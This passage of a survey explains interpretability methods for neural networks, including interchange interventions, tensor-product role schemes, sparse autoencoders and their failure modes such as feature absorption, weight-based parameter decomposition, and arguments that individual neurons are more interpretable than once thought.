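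A second experiment shows that a proposed variable can score perfectly even when the model doesn't store it. After further training, the language model BERT judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. The proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". It scored 1.00. But Geiger and colleagues found that the part of the activations they had matched to this variable could be split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Like the title neurons in the direct network, it held the information needed to compute the variable rather than the variable itself. The same check on the matching task did not find the first object's identity in the left-pair result, so that network does seem to store the comparison.

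Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023). They asked it to say "yes" only if a price fell within a given range, for example between $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The table gives the best score for each of four algorithms and the approximate score for a random rotation.

| Intermediate variables | Best score | Random rotation |
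|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second only adds another check, and together they suggest that Alpaca compares the price with each limit. The result also holds beyond the cases used to find it, since a rotation learned for the range $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.95 on the range $2.51 to $5.51. On an untrained model of the same size, the search scored at most 0.69, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and its score fell to zero in the follow-up tests. On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the two-limit algorithm still predicted the results of up to 71% of the swaps, so the mistakes probably come from the same mechanism as the right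 answers.

The evidence against the other two algorithms is weaker. Wu and colleagues searched only the tokens from the first digit of the price onwards, but the range comes earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could compute a midpoint at those earlier tokens and retrieve it later, and this search might miss it.

### Which description of order a network uses

People can describe a letter's position in a sequence in several ways. In Q M Z C, the letter Z is third from the left, second from the right, and between M and C. A network that copies or reverses sequences must record where each letter goes, but the task doesn't determine which description the network uses. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests several descriptions with a procedure called DISCOVER.

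They call the items fillers and their places roles. The researcher chooses a scheme for assigning roles, and the procedure approximates the network's encoding of a sequence as

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b.$$

$f_i$ is a list of numbers for an item and $r_i$ is a list for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ reshape the total to match the network's activations. After fitting all these numbers, McCoy and colleagues replace the network's encoding with $E$ and count how often the network still gets the whole output right. The replacement comes from a formula, whereas an interchange intervention takes it from another input.

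They tried five schemes on letter sequences: position from the left, position from the right, both positions together ("bidirectional"), the neighbouring letters, and a "bag of words" that gives every letter the same role. For language models they added schemes based on grammar or on the task.

| Network and task | Which schemes fitted |
|---|---|
| Copying letters | Bidirectional; left usually better than right |
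| Reversing letters | Bidirectional; right usually better than left |
| Alternating letters from the two ends | Bidirectional; usually neither left nor right alone |
| Sorting letters alphabetically | Bag of words fitted well |
| Seven language models, full stop after a list | Bidirectional; preceding word much worse |
| Seven language models, full stop after varied sentences | Bidirectional; grammatical role much worse |
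| GPT-OSS on arithmetic, logic, code and grammar | Roles specific to the task |

For the first three tasks, McCoy and colleagues trained ten networks of each of four designs. The bidirectional scheme averaged above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations of task and design, and 0.973 for the other. But it must do at least as well as left or right alone, because it contains both. McCoy and colleagues accept that a good fit shows only that a scheme covers what the network records. The scheme may also include distinctions that the network doesn't make. For example, the bidirectional scheme would perfectly fit a copying network that counts only from the left.

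Extra roles don't guarantee better results, though. The neighbouring-letters scheme has 729 roles and did worse than the bidirectional scheme, which has 21. On sentences, the models mostly recorded word order at the full stop, although a linguist might have expected the grammatical scheme to do best.

The full-stop results show how information is arranged but not whether the model uses it, because a separately trained network read the information. The GPT-OSS experiment addresses this by replacing the model's representations of the input at every layer and then letting the model answer. In the scheme that worked best, a role could be "second letter in the list called x", and each token also carried information about the tokens before it. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks.

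The formula also allows precise edits. To change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, McCoy and colleagues subtract the contribution of "3 in this role" and add that of "8 in this role", which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits change a role, for example by moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

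They then asked whether networks combine items with roles or store every combination separately. The Othello experiments left this question open for squares and owners. They fitted the formula on data that left out certain combinations, such as C in third place, and then tested it on those combinations. If the network stored each combination separately, the formula would do no better than chance. It did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, except for one design on the alternating task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

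### Parts that nobody thought to propose

All these experiments started with a list of candidates written by researchers. Wu and colleagues say that they are "limited by the space of causal models we think to test ourselves". If every candidate scores badly, the researcher learns that something is missing but not what. If one scores well, the researcher has no prompt to look for a better one. Wu and colleagues claim only that a perfect score identifies a correct structure, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction", and that a poor score doesn't prove that a structure is absent.

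McCoy and colleagues defend their choice by distinguishing what a network represents from how it represents it. They want to study how, so they pick tasks where it is fairly clear what the network represents. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, also specify the roles by hand, and add that knowing the concepts in advance gives them correct answers to check probes against. This is a good reason to study letter sequences, where there is nothing to represent except the letters and their order, but it helps less with tasks that nobody can already describe completely. McCoy and colleagues also point out that methods that need no labels still make assumptions, because someone has to decide whether to study neurons, attention heads or directions.

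Researchers can also avoid the problem by training a network to have the parts they want. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses interchange interventions during training to make the network implement a chosen algorithm. This could make a network easier to understand, but it doesn't show how normally trained networks divide up a task.

Researchers can also automate some of the guessing. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues developed a version of DISCOVER that forms its own roles. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a causal abstraction without a human proposing one first. The proof covers systems whose causal links have a "low-rank" structure, in which a few hidden factors can summarise many connections.

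## Learning the parts from activations or weights

An interchange intervention can only test a part that somebody has already thought of. Some researchers instead use an optimisation procedure to find the parts, then work out what each one does. The procedure searches for parts with general properties that the researchers specify, such as that few are active at once, and it is given no information about authors, birth years or discs.

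Most of these researchers look for the parts by decomposing activations, but a smaller group decomposes the weights, because activations are only the results of the computation that the weights perform.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each entry a latent. If $x$ is the list of activations at one point in the model, the encoder computes how active each latent is:

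$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero, so most latents can be off. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to how active the latents are. Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimise

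$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with latent activity, often the sum of the values in $f(x)$, and $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between accurate reconstruction and fewer active latents. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active latents. The loss doesn't measure meaning, but researchers hope that if only a few concepts are present in any one text, the latents that minimize the loss over many texts will match those concepts.

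*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents, many of which people could interpret. Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

After training, a latent has a number but no name. To name it, researchers collect the texts that activate it most, and a person or a language model writes a short description of what those texts have in common. Another language model then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the latent. Naming the latent reintroduces human concepts, because the description has to use existing words.

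The texts that activate a latent also don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this by giving a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asking for ten similar ones, and counting how many of those activated it too. In a dictionary of about a million latents, they found 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Most of these activated reliably, but 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human raters called 79% of the new texts that failed "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures. Average reliability was lower in larger dictionaries.

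### Feature splitting and feature absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, one broad latent often splits into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents instead: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

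Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate latents for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", which can be combined if a single "starts with L" category is needed. The paper also describes a worse problem, feature absorption, in which a latent seems to track a concept but fails to activate on some clear examples of it.

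The sparsity penalty causes this when one concept always comes with another. Suppose a model has a direction $s$ for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction $t$ for the word "short", both of length 1. The activations for "short" are then $s + t$, and those for another S word, such as "snake", include $s$ but not $t$. The table compares two dictionaries, leaving out everything else about the two words and taking the penalty to be the sum of the latents' values.

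| Dictionary | Latents active on "short" | Penalty on "short" | Penalty on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for $s$, one for $t$ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One latent for $s$, silent on "short"; one for $s + t$ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, so training favours the cheaper one. Its "starts with S" latent has a hole in it.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy dataset with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They then found the "short" case in a public dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" detector and fires on most S words, but on "short" a different latent, 1085, fires instead. Latent 1085's direction has only a small component along "starts with S", but it fires about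 five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the concept. Switching off latent 1085 greatly reduced the model's tendency to give the right first letter. This reduction disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent and switched off only the rest.

The model therefore encodes the fact that "short" starts with S, but a researcher who trusted latent 6510 would conclude that it doesn't. This mismatch comes from the SAE rather than from the researcher's theory of the task. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it.

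### Dictionaries of different sizes

Splitting might only mean that small dictionaries are too coarse, and that a large enough one would list the model's real concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tests this idea. The paper calls a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no part breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether a dictionary was complete, the researchers added latents to it from a larger dictionary, a method they call stitching. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilds the activations better, the added latent carried information the dictionary lacked. If it does worse, the latent duplicated something already there, and the researchers can swap it for its nearest relatives. They tested eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2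 2B. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds of latent. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure" that resembles nothing in the 768-latent dictionary. When that latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger one. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close relative in the smaller dictionary.

Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones can replace the model's features with combinations of them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would be enough, with two active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents could instead give every combination its own latent, so that only one is active at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, even though "blue square" adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

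Leask and colleagues looked for such compounds by training an SAE on the latents of another SAE. The input was the 49,152 directions in one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The new dictionary had 2,304 entries, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. To test the entries, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of them and asked it to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

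This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries overlap with simpler ones, but weaker evidence that they are only compounds. The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it reconstructed. The model might have a separate representation of Einstein that points partly towards "scientist" because the two are related. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they note that they studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the job. That is sensible, but it leaves the researcher to decide how finely to divide the model's concepts, which the method was supposed to discover.

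### Dictionaries built from random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality could distinguish a trained dictionary from a mostly random one. In one comparison, they started each latent's direction at random and kept its cosine similarity with that starting direction at 0.8 or more throughout training (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). They trained the rest of the SAE as usual. The table gives their main results, with 1 as the best possible score.

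| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the activations the SAE rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a latent's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single latent picks out a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Whether edits change one fact and leave others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the last test, a successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

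These results count against the measures, but calling the constrained dictionary "random" understates how much it could learn. Training can keep a direction at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still give it a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the SAE rebuilt 0.58 of the activations instead of 0.85, and the score for edits fell to about 0.6. But with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck, and the score for picking out a concept with one latent stayed at 0.70, level with full training in the same setting.

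Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Random directions overlap much more in 100 dimensions than in a real layer with thousands, so these exact rates may not carry over, but the experiment does show that an SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong parts. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

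Another problem with the usual scores is that they count every latent equally, even though a few account for much of the total activation. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (October 2026) ranked latents by their average share of the total activation and tested the most dominant quarter separately. A language model read a description of each latent and ranked three texts by how strongly they should activate it. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model put all three texts in the right order 61.8% of the time for the dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would do so one time in six.

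The gap is small, and Zhang and Wang found no significant difference for two of the seven SAE designs, Gated and JumpReLU. But the gap appeared in 65.2% of the SAEs, and its direction is a problem for anyone who wants to explain a model mainly through its most active latents. Zhang and Wang take it as a sign of hidden polysemanticity, meaning that latents that seem to represent single concepts still mix several.

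The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates. In one SAE, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "my" and "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired on the same token only 7 times. Their directions are nevertheless similar, and adding either one to the activations made the model more likely to produce the word "aim". Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. The SAE has two latents here because the triggers differ, while someone who looked only at the effects would probably list one part.

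### The case for decomposing weights

Researchers who decompose weights think some of these problems are inherent to studying activations. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, says that the field understands the information flowing through networks better than the machinery that processes it. An SAE dictionary shows what is present at one point in a model but not how the next layer uses it.

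Transcoders were an attempt to fix this while still working with activations. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from its input, so its latents stand in for the layer's computation. A cross-layer transcoder does this for several layers at once. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces, so it can compute things that the layer can't and may produce the right output in a different way from the model.

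Their alternative keeps the model's own architecture and splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices. A layer multiplies its input activations $a$ by a matrix $W$. Bushnaq and colleagues write

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wa \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot a)\,u_c.$$

Each part is a rank-one matrix that reads one pattern, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. It adds $u_c$ to the layer's output in proportion to how strongly the activations contain $v_c$. There can be more parts than the layer's weight matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

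There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. Here are two for the simplest one, which passes a pair of numbers through unchanged:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

If only one of the two numbers is nonzero for each input, the first split needs one part per input and the second needs both. If the two numbers are always equal or always opposite, the second split needs fewer parts. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer either split.

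### Four requirements for the parts

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for choosing among the possible splits. One is that the parts must add up to the original weights. In practice, training leaves a remainder, which they keep as an extra part and push towards zero.

Few parts should be necessary on any one input. A separate network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each part at each token, and training pushes these values down.

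It must also be possible to remove any combination of unneeded parts, fully or partly, without changing the model's output much. To check this, they replace the weights with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1.$$

A part with importance 1 has to stay fully on. A part with importance 0 may be on, off or anywhere in between, and the output should stay about the same.

A test of a decomposition needs to switch off different subsets of the unneeded parts, as well as all of them together. Suppose somebody invented a separate part for each training text, built to give the right output for that text, and marked only that part as needed. Switching off all the others would leave the output perfect, even though the parts would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. If some of the others stayed on, they would interfere and make the output wrong. Testing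 subsets also catches pairs of parts that cancel out, where removing one changes the output but removing both does not.

Finally, each part should be simple. The rank-one form helps, but Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some parts still did two unrelated jobs, one when the read pattern was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty that rises slightly faster than in proportion to how often a part is needed, so splitting such a part in two reduces the penalty.

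There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so an earlier version of the method tried random ones. The new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, also uses an adversary to find the permitted removals that damage the output most, and trains the parts to withstand them.

### The parts of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out the ones that turn tokens into activations and back. On average, the model needed 205 parts per token, about 2% of those in use.

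They then tested for splitting by running the procedure with half, one, two and four times the original number of available parts. Across this eightfold range, the number of parts that mattered at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and accuracy and sparsity hardly changed. Transcoders for the same model, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether the dictionary held about 4,000 or 32,000. Further checks suggested that the extra latents were splits of old ones.

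This is the best evidence for the weights approach. An SAE user has to choose how finely to divide the model, while this procedure seems to determine the number of parts automatically. But it does so under a particular set of penalties, and getting a consistent number of parts doesn't show that they are the right ones.

Other comparisons were closer. The parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents on a test of whether the texts that activate them have something in common. When each method was trained in its usual way, parameter decomposition kept more of the model's accuracy for a given number of active parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained all the methods for the same goals, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear lead, though the transcoders did worse on goals they had not been trained for.

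They also edited the model. Several parts were active almost only at the start of emoticons, and changing what one of these parts writes made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, and they admit that they picked an easy case. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, training worked better when the author adjusted just the one part whose description mentioned only German. Both results suggest that the descriptions are some guide to what the parts do.

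### Attention heads that share a job, and two uses of "it is"

The decomposition differed from the way researchers usually divide up attention. They tend to treat each attention head as a unit with its own function. A well-known example is the "previous-token head", which mostly attends to the token just before the current one. One head in layer 1 of this model fits the description, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

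How strongly one token attends to another depends on how well a "query" computed from the first matches a "key" computed from the second. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token, that match most strongly when the tokens are close together. These parts span several heads. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them, and removing other query parts had no visible effect. The heads may still copy different information from those tokens, but the evidence for that is weak.

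The same query part, matched with a different key part, also makes the supposed previous-token head and most of the other heads attend to punctuation and line breaks. So the head has several jobs, at least one of which it shares with other heads. A researcher who studied only this head would find a real pattern but misidentify the part of the model that produces it.

The other example concerns grammar. Linguists distinguish the existential "there" in "there is a problem", the expletive "it" in "it is unusual" (which refers to nothing), and the ordinary pronoun "it" in "it is mine". The model has a query part that responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" but usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. This query part works with two key parts to make two detectors.

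| Phrase | Linguists' category | "It" detector | "There/here/it" detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a problem | existential | no | yes |
| It is unusual | expletive | yes | yes |
| It is mine | ordinary pronoun | yes | yes |
| He is late | ordinary pronoun | no | no |

Only one of the two detectors responds to "there is", and that detector responds less to expletive "it" than the other does, so together they help to distinguish existential phrases from expletive ones. But neither detector matches a linguist's category. Both group "it is unusual" with "it is mine", although the key part for "it" tends to matter more in expletive cases. The "it" detector also sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether a larger model or a later layer would separate these categories more cleanly.

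A probe trained on the labels "existential" and "expletive" could do well on this model by comparing the two detectors, and its success would suggest that the model uses the linguists' distinction. The decomposition describes the model better, as having two overlapping detectors built around particular words. People didn't have to propose these detectors in advance, but they still needed the linguists' terms to see what was odd about them.

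### How well the parts replace the model

The parts don't yet reproduce the model very well. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model using only the parts marked as needed, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training. They point out that an SAE with 16 million latents did about as badly when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4, though comparisons between such different models are rough.

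The decomposition also fails its own removal test if the adversarial search runs long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far the output moved from the original model's. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts matter a great deal. Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, because a long search can exploit faint random interference between parts that play no real role. But the researchers can't say how much robustness is enough, and they expected to do better.

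Their diagrams of how parts influence one another are also incomplete, because they show how strongly one part affects another on a given text but not what function connects them. Nobody could run the model from the diagrams alone. The model is also tiny by current standards, at 67 million parameters, whereas researchers have trained SAEs on commercial models.

### Assumptions behind "sparse" and "simple"

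Bushnaq and colleagues say that their method makes fewer assumptions than competing methods, describing it as "letting the network itself tell us what the form of its computation is". It does assume less about that form than a transcoder does, because every combination of its parts is a set of weights that the original model could have had. But researchers still choose what the method looks for.

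Requiring sparsity assumes that the model uses only some of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted because a network without separable mechanisms would have no parts to find. The requirement also makes the result depend on the texts in the dataset. In the two-number example, the same matrix had different best splits for different inputs. If two mechanisms always operate together, no dataset can separate them. In a discussion under the forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers accepted that the method would work poorly on circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. SAEs have a related weakness, since absorption arises when one concept never appears without another.

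"Simple" is harder to defend, because nobody has a general measure of how simple a computation is. A rank-one part that is rarely needed counts as simple here, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no reason to think this is the best choice. They want a short description of the computation, but they minimise the length of a description of the weights in use. The two can differ, and another definition of simplicity could produce other parts from the same weights.

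The Clock algorithm for modular addition shows how this could go wrong. It places numbers around a circle, which needs two dimensions. If a matrix passes the circle's two coordinates through unchanged, splitting it into two rank-one parts means choosing a pair of axes. Nearly every number needs both parts whichever axes the procedure picks, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer one pair to another. Bushnaq and colleagues can merge rank-one parts into larger ones afterwards, which could put such a circle back together. How readily parts merge depends on a setting that the researchers chose without careful tuning.

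## Treating neurons as the parts

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both replace a network's neurons with learned parts, which is only worthwhile if the neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata argues that most neurons are interpretable, and that researchers misread them because they used the wrong categories. Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, where a neuron seemed to have two functions until Nanda relabelled the discs "mine" and "yours".

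Cammarata, who studied neurons at OpenAI before joining Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs out of neurons combines unrelated concepts in the same neuron wherever they don't interfere. Many different groupings would work about equally well, so the way one neuron groups concepts would reveal very little. If Cammarata is right, researchers can learn something from the grouping about which concepts the network treats as similar, and they can study it without training a second model.

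### Cats, cars and dogs in an early image model

The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual account: cats and cars share no underlying feature "as far as anyone can tell", and the neuron came to respond to both by chance. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay. If so, the neuron should also fire on other V shapes, such as ice-cream cones, and fire much less on cat faces and cars in photos where no V is visible.

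The other famous example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in the same model in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons would read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that the connections are ordinary generalisation and composition. If nothing reads the combination, the circuit is poor evidence of storage. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

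Still, almost no neuron in InceptionV1's last layer made sense. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret. Engineers have since changed such networks to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata made these changes without altering the model's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

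Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is a better test than rereading old examples because the two hypotheses predict different results. If superposition is right, a smaller network should put more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata instead found that smaller networks had neurons for coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, which split into neurons for specific cars in larger networks. This is strong evidence that a network can run short of neurons without mixing unrelated concepts. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent than a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories.

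### How "iy" became "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron adds new triggers related to the ones it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then began to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy".

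Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would probably think the fragment of spelling and the phrase about home repairs were unrelated. The connection between them is visible in the training history. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least readable neurons, they too had expanded to respond to related features.

However, a shared history doesn't show that the finished network treats the triggers as one thing. The word "salary" comes from the Latin for salt, but people use it without thinking of salt. A long enough chain of small steps can also connect almost any two things. To find out whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one part of the finished model, researchers have to look at what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output.

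### Counting readable neurons

The essay contrasts its results with two from 2023. Bricken and colleagues had rated the neurons of their one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, Cammarata estimates the following:

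| What the audit found | Share of neuron poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The unit here is a pole, which is half a neuron. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's input, and $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor determines whether $a$ is positive or negative. The positive and negative activations are the neuron's two poles.

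Counting a neuron's two poles separately makes sense because they have opposite effects on the model, but it gives a higher share with one main job than counting whole neurons would. For example, 100 neurons have 200 poles. If 90% of the poles have one main job, the 20 that don't could belong to 20 different neurons, leaving only 80 neurons with one main job at each pole. Even those 80 could each have two unrelated jobs, one per pole.

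The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become, because the models, tools, scoring and unit all changed. Cammarata doesn't treat the 90% as precise, and says early readers of the essay felt lost without a rough number.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what neurons output instead. Each neuron has a fixed output vector $w$, and when its activation is $a$, it adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream. Whatever activates the neuron, it can only add a positive or negative multiple of $w$.

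The main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron fires when the model has to name either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have almost nothing in common, but both times the neuron adds "John". Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$, the direction that represents the name. An automated description based on when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

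To translate output vectors into words, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced as a way to find the concepts a model is poised to put into words. Suppose a researcher makes a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and watches how the final layer responds. A Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for every pair of numbers in the two layers. The J-lens averages the tables over many positions in many texts:

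$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$. Multiplying a direction $v$ by $J_\ell$ gives its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own last steps then turn that effect into a score for each word in its vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,v)$$

The function norm rescales the numbers, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to choose its next token. For the John neuron, $v$ is $-w$.

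An average can hide what a neuron does in one context, and it can also be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It found the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably. Shone and Dunlap use the lens but also test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

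They use these methods to answer three common objections to studying neurons.

| Objection | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| A neuron fires on unrelated inputs | It adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | They are, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact |

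The 1% result comes from outside Goodfire and supports Cammarata, but it is a share of cases, while the 90% is a share of poles. A neuron could also add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, without ever adding both at once.

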